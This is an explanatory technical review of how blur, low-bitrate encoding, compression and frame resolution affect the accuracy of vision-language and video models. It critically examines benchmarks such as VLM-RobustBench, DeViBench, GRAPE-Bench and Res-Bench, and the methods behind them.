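*VLM-RobustBench* applies 49 distortions to still images, most of them at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. The version presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from five families, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini. The blur figures below come from an earlier version that tested 11 models, and are averages over nine of those models. The earlier version used 532 questions from MMMU-Pro and 869 from MMBench, a broader test of perception and reasoning.

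The paper's main result is that the visible strength of a distortion poorly predicts how much it lowers accuracy. Glass blur at low severity, which makes an image look slightly rough, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro. Darkening an image to a tenth of its brightness looks far worse to a person but lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on MMBench.

This mismatch is clearest between different kinds of distortion. Within one kind, greater severity can lower accuracy more, as it does for the InternVL3.5 family on MMBench. Zoom blur in this table imitates a lens zooming during the exposure, which streaks detail outwards from the centre.

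| Average loss (points) | Low severity | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Zoom blur | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

The reversed order for glass blur appears in other families too, so it is unlikely to be chance. It may come from how the test defines severity. Glass blur usually smooths the image, randomly swaps nearby pixels and smooths the image again. *VLM-RobustBench* lists only the amount of smoothing as changing with severity (σ = 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3). If the swapping stays the same, stronger smoothing hides more of the scrambled pixels, which may make the supposedly severe image easier to interpret.

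*VLM-RobustBench* also counts how often a distortion lowers accuracy less at a higher severity than at a lower one. This happened in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. These percentages probably overstate the problem because they include reversals of any size. One answer on MMBench changes the score by about 0.1 points, so a distortion with almost no effect can easily produce a reversal by chance.

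*VLM-RobustBench* proposes that slight glass blur does so much harm because it rearranges the local structure of image patches, and the vision encoder was trained on patches with ordinary structure. Darkening preserves that structure. The explanation fits the overall ranking of the distortions, but the study did not test it, for example by retraining an encoder or comparing encoders with different patch sizes. It also can't fully explain blur, because a Gaussian filter rearranges nothing and still lowered accuracy by 14 points in GRAPE-Bench. Loss of detail explains that drop more simply.

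Compared with a run without images, seeing the image raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by fewer points on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, but it removed a larger share of the image's benefit, about 45% compared with 17%.

### When blur leaves accuracy unchanged

Some image tests find that mild blur does no harm or even raises accuracy, but the gains are small enough to be chance. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the mildest Gaussian blur raised accuracy on MMMU-Pro by less than half a point, or fewer than three answers out of 532, and the paper treats gains of this size as possible noise. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older image model. Defocus raised four of its seven benchmark scores by between 0.2 and 1.1 points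 but lowered the other three by much more, 7 to 9% of their value.

Resizing could explain why mild blur often has no effect, because shrinking a frame also shrinks the blur. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 pixels in a frame 1920 pixels wide has σ = 0.6 pixels after the frame is resized to a width of 768, and the resizing alone would have removed most of the affected detail. Resizing can't protect a model from stronger blur. In GRAPE-Bench, InternVL3.5-8B received frames of 448 × 448 pixels and still lost 16.4 points from defocus, more than the 14.1 points lost by Qwen3-VL-8B, which has a higher pixel limit for short clips.

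Easy questions can also hide how much blur lowers accuracy. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested blur on "compressed" models, meaning models that are built smaller or stored with fewer bits per parameter so that they can run on phones and other devices with little memory. It compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stored with 4 bits per parameter, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about 0.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

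The blur test used 100 image tasks that both models had completed correctly with sharp images. After Gaussian blur, each model got 97 right, a loss of 3 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 7). The test was therefore too small to rule out either no effect or a moderate one. The blur was also milder than its stated σ of 2 implies, because Erol's 5 × 5 kernel cuts the Gaussian off two pixels from its centre, leaving an effective spread of about 1.3 pixels. The pool of tasks included captions, which counted as correct if they shared at least one content word with the reference.

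Erol then ran the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same images. It scored 97% both with and without blur, which Erol takes as a sign that 4-bit storage makes the model more sensitive. The selection of images could also explain the difference. Erol kept only images that the 4-bit model had got right, so it started at 100% and any changed answer lowered its score. The 16-bit model started with three wrong answers, so its score could also rise. A 3-billion-parameter version fell from 81% to 77%, which is also too small a change to establish an effect of model size.

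Accuracy can also stay the same because the model was making little use of the image. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro from seeing the images, the smallest gain of the nine models, and 74% of all distortions raised its score above its clean score. So many kinds of damage are unlikely to help. A clean score that was slightly low by chance would produce the same pattern, because every distorted score is compared with it.

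*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how blur affects answers about single images by increasing Gaussian blur step by step. It records how many answers still match the model's answer to the sharp image, how many have matched at every step so far, and how accurate those unchanged answers are. Answers that stay unchanged and correct after the relevant detail has gone probably come from the model's language prior or from cues in the question. In one example, a model had to read two numbers and subtract them. As the blur increased, the numbers it reported kept changing, but its explanation always ended with the same correct difference. A test that scored only the final answer would have rated the model as completely robust to blur.

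## How low can the bitrate go before answers fail?

Heavy compression removes fine detail, much as defocus does, but system designers can choose how much to remove. A lower bitrate saves bandwidth and reduces delay, so they want the lowest one that still gives correct answers. That bitrate depends largely on the question. In one general test, compression to 200 kilobits per second (kbps) turned only 8% of answers from right to wrong. In a test with mostly questions about text, a model needed more than 3,000 kbps to reach 90% accuracy.

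### Does accuracy stop rising above a certain bitrate?

Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy saturates, meaning that above some bitrate a clearer picture doesn't improve the answers. In their example, a person restocking a shelf asks a live assistant to check the products. Gemini Live, Google's video assistant, answered correctly at 968 kbps and at higher bitrates. At a low bitrate, the products were blurred and the answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model, made the same mistakes with the same frames, so the errors probably came from the missing detail, not a weak model.

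For any single question, some saturation is almost inevitable, because a higher bitrate can't improve an answer that is already correct. The figure of 968 kbps illustrates this but can't serve as a general threshold, since it comes from one recording, one request and one assistant. The same bitrate also preserves different amounts of detail in different videos. At 30 frames a second, 968 kbps allows one bit for about every 29 pixels at 1280 × 720, but only one for about every 64 pixels at 1920 × 1080.

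In a broader check, Wu and colleagues re-encoded the videos of StreamingBench, a test of questions about streaming video, from about 4,000 kbps to 200 kbps and found that 8% of the questions were degradation-sensitive. They do not report how many answers changed from wrong to right, so we know only that accuracy fell by at most 8 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues conclude that StreamingBench is too easy because coarse shapes are enough to answer most of its questions, while real users often ask about details. This is plausible for an assistant that reads labels and screens, but they present no sample of real users' questions. If people mostly ask about objects, places and events, the 8% figure may reflect their experience better than a harder test would.

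### DeViBench: questions selected because they fail

DeViBench is that harder test. Wu and colleagues built it with an automatic pipeline:

1. The pipeline takes videos from an existing test, encodes a copy of each at 200 kbps with H.265, and places the original and the copy side by side in one video.
2. A video LLM, Qwen3-VL-Plus, compares the two halves and writes questions that depend on the difference in quality, together with the answers.
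3. A second model, Qwen2.5-Omni, answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the copy. The pipeline keeps the question only if the first answer is right and the second is wrong. About 25% of the questions pass.
4. A third model, GLM-4.6V, answers the remaining questions. If its answer disagrees with the accepted one, the pipeline drops the question. About 89% pass.

This left 1,968 questions, 22.57% of those generated, and cost about $48. *Chat with AI* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, had described the side-by-side comparison and the right-then-wrong filter. The larger version replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones, because the options gave hints and let a model guess correctly a quarter of the time. Another language model judges whether an open answer means the same as the reference answer.

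People checked 100 of the questions. They could answer 96, and they found 93 of the reference answers correct. If the share of correct reference answers is the same across the whole set, even a perfect model would score about 93%.

Questions about text make up 81.86% of DeViBench. Another 11.53% concern attributes such as colour, 3.56% concern objects and 2.54% counting, while actions and spatial relations together make up about half a per cent. A single frame is enough to answer 91.72% of the questions. DeViBench therefore mainly tests reading text in compressed frames, and it provides little evidence about how low bitrates affect the recognition of movement or the order of events.

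The filter also makes DeViBench unsuitable for estimating how often answers fail in ordinary use. The pipeline kept only questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly from the original and incorrectly from the copy, so the model's accuracy on them falls from 100% to 0% by construction, apart from random variation between runs.

To estimate the failure rate F in ordinary use, one would need

F = q · f₁ + (1 − q) · f₂,

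where q is the share of users' questions that resemble those in DeViBench, f₁ is the failure rate for these questions and f₂ is the failure rate for all others. DeViBench can help to estimate f₁ but contains no information about q. Suppose that f₁ is 61% and f₂ is 2%. If 5% of users' questions resemble DeViBench, about 5% of all answers fail. If half of them do, about 32% fail.

### Accuracy at different bitrates

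Wu and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with bitrate using GLM-4.6V-Flash, a 9-billion-parameter model that they had not used to filter the questions. With ordinary H.265 encoding, it answered 39% of the questions correctly at 290 kbps. It reached 90% only above 3,171 kbps, more than three times the bitrate at which the shelf example saturated.

The two results are compatible if each question has its own saturation point. Let bᵢ be the lowest bitrate at which a model can answer question i. Ignoring guesses and errors unrelated to quality, accuracy at bitrate b is then

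A(b) = share of questions with bᵢ ≤ b.

Large lettering close to the camera may have a bᵢ of a few hundred kbps, while small print across a room may need several thousand. Because bᵢ varies between questions, average accuracy rises gradually with bitrate, even though each answer changes at a single point. Capping every video at 968 kbps because one example had saturated there would lose correct answers to questions that need a higher bitrate.

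Accuracy at the low end of the curve is lower than it would be for a more ordinary mix of questions, because DeViBench excludes questions that Qwen2.5-Omni could answer at 200 kbps. At the upper end, wrong reference answers limit accuracy to about 93%. The curve is close to that limit at 90%, so the last few points before saturation are hard to measure.

Total bitrate also doesn't fully measure what the model receives. When the encoder concentrated its bits on the parts of the picture relevant to the question, the same model reached 90% at 908 kbps.

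### Low bitrate and bitstream errors in GRAPE-Bench

GRAPE-Bench is a better guide to losses on general questions about everyday video because it did not select its questions for failure. Low-bitrate encoding lowered the average accuracy of 23 open-weight models from 80.6% to 69.6% (He et al.). This was the third-largest loss among the twelve corruptions, after the obscuring glass and defocus. Bitstream errors caused the smallest loss, from 80.7% to 76.4%.

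| Average loss (points) | All questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bitrate | 11.0 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 to 14.7 |
| Bitstream errors | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 to 6.4 |

He and colleagues do not state the bitrate that produced the 11.0-point loss. They describe the method only as constrained H.264 encoding, though the code they plan to release should contain the parameters. Until the bitrate is known, the result shows that some low bitrate harms every model tested, but designers cannot use it to decide which bitrates to avoid. It also can't be compared directly with the 8% from StreamingBench, since the GRAPE-Bench encoding may have been harsher or milder than 200 kbps.

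Larger models usually lost less at low bitrate. In the Qwen3.5 family, the loss fell from 13.6 points at 2 billion parameters to 8.0 at 27 billion, although the smallest model, with 0.8 billion, lost only 11.3.

Bitstream errors may harm performance less than a low bitrate does because they often damage only part of the picture for part of the video, whereas a low bitrate removes fine detail from nearly every frame. If undamaged frames make up for damaged ones, models that receive more frames should lose less, but the results give little support for this. The twelve Qwen and Cosmos-Reason2 models lost 4.2 points on average, and the other eleven, most of which receive far fewer frames from longer clips, lost 4.5. Alternatively, the test may have damaged only a small part of each file, but He and colleagues do not state the error rate.

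### Which content fails first?

Small text is the clearest example of what low bitrates damage, because its thin strokes consist almost entirely of the fine patterns that the encoder rounds away. Dense scenes are also vulnerable because the encoder has to spread the same number of bits over more detail.

Wu and colleagues add two factors that concern the model's knowledge rather than the picture. General knowledge can make up for missing detail in a familiar object but not in an unfamiliar one, and an earlier clear frame helps only if it showed the same object. The hardest case combines all four factors, as when someone picks up an unfamiliar medicine in a crowded cupboard just after the connection has slowed. The two knowledge factors are reasonable explanations, but Wu and colleagues do not test them separately, for example by comparing familiar and unfamiliar products at the same bitrate.

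Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about text in *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion*, a study of single images. They compressed the images of two general tests, MME and MMBench, with ELIC, a codec (a method of encoding and decoding images) based on a neural network. Models still read text and recognised the overall scene fairly well, but they became much worse at counting objects.

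Text size probably explains the disagreement. The reading questions that Liu and colleagues describe involve large lettering, such as the name in a logo, and some need only a yes or no. DeViBench's questions require open answers about whatever text became illegible at 200 kbps. A shop sign can therefore stay readable under compression that makes the dose on a label illegible. DeViBench may have few counting questions because questions about illegible text are easier for a model to generate when it compares two versions of a video, so the small number does not show that counting is robust.

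To explain the losses, Liu and colleagues compared the vectors that a vision encoder computes from an image before and after compression. They did this layer by layer, using cosine similarity:

- In the early and middle layers, which respond to edges, textures and local shapes, the similarity declined slowly.
- At the start of the deep layers, where the encoder begins to combine local detail with the wider scene, it dropped sharply.
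- In the last layers, which represent the scene as a whole, it partly recovered.

They call the features at the point of the sharp drop "cross-level features". Counting strawberries requires them because the model must both separate each berry from its neighbours and recognise that they are all strawberries. Slight damage to the edges can disrupt this combination even when the model can still easily identify the fruit as strawberries.

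The same drop and recovery appeared in three vision encoders, CLIP, InternViT and SigLIP, although SigLIP had two drops. The pattern fits the counting errors but does not prove that the damaged features cause them. The language model normally receives its tokens from one of the last layers, where average similarity has already recovered. If the damaged features do cause the errors, those tokens must lack detail needed for counting despite their high average similarity. Liu and colleagues did not test this, for example by restoring the damaged features and checking whether the counts improved.

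### Lost detail or unfamiliar artefacts?

A model can also fail because compression artefacts are unfamiliar, even when enough detail remains. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (2025) separates the two causes for single images. Let S(X, θ) be the score of a model with parameters θ on original images X, let X̂ be the compressed images, and let θ* be the parameters after further training on compressed images. Then

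S(X, θ) − S(X̂, θ) = [S(X, θ) − S(X̂, θ*)] + [S(X̂, θ*) − S(X̂, θ)].

The first bracket is the information gap, the loss that remains after training. The second is the generalisation gap, the loss from unfamiliarity, which training removes. Across six combinations of three codecs and two image tests, the information gap ranged from 3.9 to 15.3 points and the generalisation gap from 2.4 to 29.5. The generalisation gap accounted for 14% to 81% of the total loss, depending on the codec and the test.

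These shares depend on how well the training worked. If the model does not learn to use a detail that survives compression, the calculation counts that detail as lost. Liu and colleagues saw only marginal gains when they trained a multimodal model and left the codec unchanged, so training may bring little benefit. The lowest safe bitrate for a video LLM may therefore change with training.

### A codec designed for multimodal models

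Ordinary codecs are designed to make pictures look right to people. Liu and colleagues designed their codec, CoTAM, to preserve the information a vision encoder needs. It changes both encoding and decoding.

Before encoding, the first three layers of CLIP produce a coarse map of which areas attract the most attention. For an image of 336 × 336 pixels, an 8 × 8 grid is enough. Each cell tells the codec to use fewer bits than usual, the usual number or more, and the whole map takes up only 128 bits. After decoding, a small added network computes corrections from the encoded data and adds them to the patch vectors of the decoded picture. Training minimises

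L = 0.1 · L_low + 1 · L_high,

where L_low measures the error in the patch vectors at the start of the vision encoder and L_high the error in its final output. The first term protects edges and textures, and the second protects the meaning of the scene. Leaving out either one gave worse results.

CoTAM needed on average 35.99% fewer bits than ELIC to reach the same scores on six image tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image model. A version built on a newer codec, DCAE, used 31.05% fewer bits.

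There is much less evidence for video. Liu and colleagues applied CoTAM separately to each frame that a video LLM would sample, typically 16 or 32 per video. On Video-MME, a general test of questions about video, it performed better than the codec it was built on, but they show this only as curves, without stating the bitrate saving or the accuracy gain. They also don't compare it with a video codec such as H.265, which also copies from neighbouring frames, so the 36% saving cannot be taken as a saving over ordinary video streaming.

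Liu and colleagues reply that sampled frames are so far apart that little can be copied from one to the next. This argument holds if the phone knows in advance which frames the server will use. Encoding took about 0.18 seconds per image in their timing test, fast enough for two frames a second but not for 30. The attention map also doesn't take the user's question into account, so it may assign extra bits to a face when the user wants to read the label.

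### Encoding visual tokens instead of pixels

Another option is to run the vision encoder on the device and send visual tokens instead of a picture. In *Compressing AI Traffic*, Heidari, Tavakoli and Kannala (2026) tested how far these tokens can be compressed. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model receives the final visual tokens and three further sets of vectors from earlier layers of the vision encoder. They rounded the values in all four sets with an existing standard for compressing neural-network data, much as a video encoder rounds its coefficients, and left the model unchanged. The table shows the model's accuracy on 100 Video-MME questions.

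| Reduction in token data | Data left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% |
| 94.09% | 5.91% | 76% |
| 98.09% | 1.91% | 72% |
| 98.68% | 1.32% | 71% |
| 99.08% | 0.92% | 64% |
| 99.54% | 0.46% | 49% |
| 99.87% | 0.13% | 33% |
| Tokens replaced by zeros | – | 21% |

Accuracy hardly changed until about 98% of the data had been removed, then fell sharply. Each percentage point is one question, so the differences in the first four rows are too small to interpret. GPT-4's scores for the video summaries followed the same pattern. The decoded vectors differed greatly from the originals, with their values clustered on a few levels, so the language model seems to rely more on coarse relations between tokens than on precise numbers.

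The score of 21% without visual information is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, but only because 45% of the replies did not name a valid option. Of the 55 valid replies, 21 (38%) were correct. Some questions were evidently answerable without the video, so the plateau is slightly less impressive than it looks.

The collapse looks sudden partly because the table gives the reduction as a percentage. When the reduction rises from 98.09% to 99.87%, the remaining data shrinks by a factor of about 15, and accuracy falls from 72% to 33%. In DeViBench, accuracy falls from 90% to 39% as the bitrate drops from 3,171 to 290 kbps, a factor of 11. The tests are too different to show which method is more robust, but a steep fall after a plateau is not unique to tokens. Video-MME was not designed to test small print, so the plateau could end much earlier for questions about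 labels.

Heidari and colleagues measured the 98% reduction against uncompressed tokens, which are so large that the compressed tokens can still need more bits than encoded video. In Qwen3-VL-8B, each token position has four vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, or 262,144 bits in total. A reduction of 98.09% leaves about 5,000 bits. Each token covers 32 × 32 pixels in two frames, so a 1280 × 720 video sampled at two frames a second produces roughly 900 tokens a second. Sending them would take about 4.5 megabits a second, more than H.265 needed to reach 90% in DeViBench. Frames of half the width and height would need about 1.1 megabits a second. Heidari and colleagues did not compare tokens with encoded video at the same bitrate, so it is unknown which would give better answers.

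Sending tokens also requires a device that can run the vision encoder, and smart glasses may not be able to. The server never receives the pixels, so it can't later crop the syrup label at full size.

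## How much resolution does a model need?

A video LLM can often tell what happens in a video from frames only 320 pixels wide, but it needs larger frames to read text. With a fixed pixel budget, larger frames also mean fewer frames, so the best frame size depends on the length of the video as well as on the question.

A model can receive too few pixels because the source video has few or because the model's own software shrinks a sharp video. The digits on the syrup label may look the same in both cases. If the software shrank them, a crop, a larger pixel budget or fewer frames can bring them back, but a low-resolution source needs a better recording.

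### How software shrinks a sharp video

GRAPE-Bench's test protocol shows how much this shrinking varies between models. He and colleagues gave their Qwen and Cosmos-Reason2 models a budget of 25,165,824 pixels per video, shared among all frames. If B is this budget, N the number of frames and W × H the size of the source, each frame gets at most

min(W · H, B / N) pixels.

The models sample two frames a second, up to 768 frames, so N grows with the length of the video until the video is 6 minutes and 24 seconds long. The table applies this to a 1920 × 1080 recording in which the digits on the syrup label are 20 pixels high. It does not account for any separate limit on the size of a single frame.

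| Length of video | Frames | Pixels per frame | Approximate size | Height of the digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 | 1,258,000 | 1496 × 841 | 15.6 pixels |
| 30 seconds | 60 | 419,000 | 864 × 486 | 9.0 pixels |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 105,000 | 432 × 243 | 4.5 pixels |
| 6 minutes 24 seconds | 768 | 32,768 | 241 × 136 | 2.5 pixels |

The budget covers only 12 frames of this size, or six seconds of video, so frames shrink in longer clips. A label filmed with the same camera from the same distance may therefore be readable in a 30-second clip but illegible in a 6-minute one. Beyond 768 frames, the frames stop shrinking and the gaps between them grow instead.

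InternVL3.5, another model in the test, gets 32 frames of 448 × 448 pixels (about 201,000 each), however long the video is. The commercial models get up to 32 JPEG frames of at most 768 pixels on the long side, or up to 768 × 432 (about 332,000 pixels) for a widescreen video. A Qwen model receives larger frames than the commercial models for clips of up to about 38 seconds, and larger frames than InternVL3.5 for clips of up to about 63 seconds. For longer videos it receives smaller frames, but many more of them.

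He et al. ran the commercial models only on real driving clips, which last at most 30 seconds. For a 15-second clip, a Qwen model can receive about 839,000 pixels per frame within the budget, 2.5 times as many as a commercial model received. A performance gap between the two on distant road signs could therefore come from the resolution each interface supplies rather than from the models themselves.

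GRAPE-Bench does not measure how much this shrinking lowers accuracy. The clean and corrupted videos are both shrunk, so the accuracy loss between them does not include the effect of shrinking, and none of the twelve corruptions reduces the resolution.

### More frames or sharper frames?

With a fixed budget, doubling the number of frames halves the pixels in each one and reduces its width and height by about 29%. Suppose the syrup label faces the camera for two seconds in a ten-minute video, and the model needs digits at least 8 pixels high. The GRAPE-Bench budget then allows at most 75 frames, one every 8 seconds, so the chance that one of them shows the label is only one in four. With 768 frames, at least two will show the label, but the digits will be only 2.5 pixels high. Neither setting is much use for reading the dose, though 768 small frames would work well for finding when the person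 picked up the bottle.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency*, measured this trade-off on three tests of questions about long videos: Video-MME, MLVU and LVBench. They gave each model about 5,760 visual tokens and spent them in three ways. At quarter resolution, each side of the frame is a quarter of its original length, so a 1280 × 720 frame becomes 320 × 180 and takes only 20 to 30 tokens. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B were:

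| Frames and resolution | Video-MME | MLVU | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 frames, full | 57.8% | 58.9% | 38.6% |
| 64 frames, half | 62.3% | 65.4% | 40.9% |
| 256 frames, quarter | 64.4% | 69.4% | 43.7% |

Five other models, including the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also scored higher on all three tests with the 256 small frames than with the 16 large ones. VideoLLaMA3-7B's score of 64.4% on Video-MME with 64 frames looks wrong, because the model scored only 46.8% with 16 frames and 50.0% with 256. No other result in the study shows a jump like this.

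These gains come from the extra frames rather than the lower resolution. The median Video-MME video lasts about eight minutes, so a model given 16 frames gets one every 30 seconds and will miss many events. When Dong and colleagues kept 16 frames but halved their width and height, average accuracy on the three tests fell from 51.8% to 49.9%. Resolution also mattered when frames were plentiful. With 512 frames, Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.9% at half resolution and 82.1% at quarter resolution on EgoLongQA, a set of ten-minute videos from wearable cameras.

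Extra frames add decoding time, which the token count doesn't include. In one timing test, decoding took 5.4 seconds per video for 256 frames and 3.3 seconds for 128. Using smaller frames saves little of this time, because the decoder must reconstruct each frame at full size before the software can shrink it.

The trade-off looks different when a system first picks the frames that seem relevant to the question. *LDDR* (2026) does this by comparing the question with each frame and avoiding frames that resemble one another. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on LongVideoBench, another long-video test, using the same budget for three settings. Accuracy was 59.8% with 8 large frames, 61.0% with 16 medium ones and 59.3% with 32 small ones. These scores are too close to rank, since the validation set has 1,337 questions and each score therefore has a standard error of about 1.3 points. One likely reason for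 the similar scores is that eight well-chosen frames already contain most of the evidence.

*Q-Frame* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an older study, found a much larger loss. It also picked relevant frames from LongVideoBench and passed them to Qwen2-VL-7B. Accuracy was 57.6% with only high-resolution frames, 55.9% with only medium frames, which have a quarter of the pixels, and 49.0% with only low-resolution frames, which have a sixteenth.

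The high-resolution run used eight frames, but the results table doesn't list frame counts for the other two runs. If they also used eight, the drop is due to resolution alone. If they followed the paper's rule for keeping the token count equal, the low-resolution run used all 128 candidate frames, so the system didn't select among them.

| Study and model | Test | Frames | Pixels per frame | Accuracy |
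|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B | Video-MME | 16 → 256 | cut to 1/16 | 57.8% → 64.4% |
| Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B | Video-MME | 16 → 16 | cut to 1/4 | 57.8% → 56.3% |
| Dong and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | EgoLongQA | 512 → 512 | cut to 1/4 | 85.9% → 82.1% |
| *LDDR*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LongVideoBench | 8 → 32 | cut to 1/4 | 59.8% → 59.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | LongVideoBench | 8 → unclear | cut to 1/16 | 57.6% → 49.0% |

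The rows differ in frame size as well as the number of frames, because "low resolution" doesn't mean the same size in every study. The eight high-resolution frames in the Q-Frame study took about 283 tokens each. If Qwen2-VL uses one token for every 28 × 28 pixels of an image, as Qwen2.5-VL does, those frames were about 628 × 353 pixels, and the low-resolution ones about 157 × 88. The smallest frames in *LDDR* had about 50,000 pixels, or 299 × 168 in widescreen, which is more than three times the estimate for Q-Frame's low-resolution frames. A model that copes well with frames 300 pixels wide may still do badly at 157.

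Newer models may also use small frames better. In discussing the limits of their study, Dong and colleagues remark that the models they tested stay accurate under aggressive downscaling and that older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT, which they did not test, may degrade more sharply. Comparing their result with the Q-Frame result cannot show whether newer models are better at this, because the two studies differ in test, frame selection and frame size as well as model.

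### Which questions need sharp frames?

Dong and colleagues also shrank 16 frames to quarter resolution and ranked the question categories of Video-MME by how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell most on reading text and recognising attributes such as colour, and hardly at all on recognising actions and reasoning about time.

They conclude that no single frame size suits every question, because accuracy was higher in the two sensitive categories with 64 half-resolution frames and in the others with 256 quarter-resolution frames. The evidence that the sensitive categories do better with fewer, larger frames is weak. Accuracy in those categories was 72.7% with the larger frames and 71.9% with the smaller ones, a difference of about six answers, since they make up about 26% of the 2,700 questions. On the remaining questions, the smaller frames led by 3.2 percentage points, or about 64 answers.

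Their method LoHi does better by combining the two kinds of input. It gives the model 128 quarter-resolution frames as a video and eight of the same frames at full resolution as separate images, again within about 5,760 tokens. Even when the sharp images were evenly spaced, accuracy in the sensitive categories rose to 76.6%, 4.8 points more than with 256 small frames. Accuracy on the other questions stayed at about 62%. So a few sharp frames helped where detail mattered, and halving the number of small frames did no visible harm.

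However, the choice of sharp frames can greatly affect accuracy. On 206 MLVU questions that ask how often an action occurs, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 41.7% with the small frames alone. Adding eight evenly spaced sharp images lowered this to 29.1%, while adding eight chosen for relevance and variety raised it to 53.4%. The model may have counted the actions in the sharp images and neglected the rest of the video, though Dong and colleagues did not check this.

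*LDDR* varies the resolution frame by frame. It represents each frame as a vector φ, weighted by the frame's relevance to the question, and defines its importance as

I = ‖φ − Pφ‖²,

where P projects onto the space spanned by the vectors of the other selected frames. The more a frame adds that the others lack, the more tokens it gets, within fixed limits. Near-duplicates get few tokens or drop out. This gave better scores than frames of equal size in 12 of 16 comparisons, though a frame can be unusual without containing the small print that the question asks about. In 50 cases where equal-sized frames led to a correct answer and *LDDR*'s variable ones did not, a manual check attributed 15 errors to possibly insufficient resolution.

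Another option is to add sharp frames only when the model's first answer seems uncertain. Dong and colleagues first ran Qwen3-VL-4B on 128 small frames and measured the entropy of its answer, which is high when the probability is spread over several options. They ran the model again with sharp frames only when the entropy exceeded a threshold, which happened for 37% of the Video-MME questions. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7%, compared with 65.8% when they used sharp frames for every question. They tuned the threshold on a tenth of the same test, so other videos may need a different one.

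### Does accuracy change smoothly with size?

The video studies compare two or three frame sizes. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve sizes, but on single images. They selected 1,200 questions about images more than 1,344 pixels wide and high, excluding any that two strong models could both answer without the image. They resized each image so that its longer side measured 112, 224, 336 and so on up to 1,344 pixels, giving 14,400 samples.

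To measure stability, they add up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, whether up or down:

ACE = Σ |Aᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ|.

ACE stands for "absolute continuous error", and Li and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of instability. But steady improvement raises it too. If D is the sum of all the drops, then

ACE = (A_largest − A_smallest) + 2D.

| Model | Accuracy at 112 pixels | At 448 | At 1,344 | ACE (points) | Part due to drops (2D) |
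|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 53.2% | 59.9% | 29.9 | 6.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.5% | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 40.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 51.0% | 56.7% | 15.7 | 1.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL has the highest ACE of the eight models tested, but nearly four fifths of it is the ordinary gain from seeing a larger image. Its largest drop was 2.1 points, or about 25 answers, which could be partly chance. MiniCPM-o 2.6 has the third-highest ACE even though it never got worse as images grew, and a model that ignored the image entirely would get a perfect score of zero. The results therefore show a strong dependence on image size below about 450 pixels more clearly than they show erratic behaviour.

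The effect of resolution also depends on the type of question. Straight lines fitted to the results show accuracy rising by about 2 points on coarse perception and about 46 points on reading text between the smallest and largest sizes. A straight line describes reading poorly, because accuracy climbs steeply once the letters become legible and then levels off.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Li and colleagues also trained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on spatial questions with images of mixed sizes. Average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, while ACE fell only from 22.4 to 22.0 points, so the training improved the answers more than their stability.

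### Lost detail or fewer tokens?

Shrinking an image does two things in models that accept variable sizes. It removes detail, and it also reduces the number of visual tokens, which gives the model less room to represent whatever detail remains. Enlarging the shrunken image back to its original size separates the two effects, because it restores the number of tokens but not the detail:

A_full − A_small = (A_full − A_enlarged) + (A_enlarged − A_small).

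The first bracket is the loss from missing detail, and the second is the loss from having fewer tokens. For video, all three runs must also use the same frames. Dong and colleagues' comparison of 16 full-size and 16 half-size frames measures only the total loss, because the half-size frames had both less detail and fewer tokens. Blur and low-bitrate encoding remove detail without changing the number of tokens, so they correspond to the first bracket.

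Li and colleagues tried two related manipulations on single images, padding and super-resolution. Padding surrounds a small image with blank pixels, which adds tokens but no content. Super-resolution enlarges the image with a neural network that fills in plausible detail. The baseline scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Change in longer side | Small image | Padded | Super-resolution | Original image at the larger size |
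|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 → 448 pixels | 44.5% | 44.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% |
| 448 → 896 pixels | 53.2% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 59.8% |

Super-resolution recovered only about a third of the gap in the first row and two fifths in the second, so most of the loss seems to come from missing detail. Padding did almost nothing for the smallest images but helped the 448-pixel ones nearly as much as super-resolution did. Accuracy fell slightly below the baseline when Li and colleagues padded images of either size to 1,344 pixels.

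Neither manipulation isolates the second bracket. Padding adds tokens only for blank space, so the picture still occupies as many tokens as before. Super-resolution spreads the picture over more tokens but also adds invented detail, which can be wrong. Ordinary enlargement, which only interpolates between existing pixels, would be a cleaner test.
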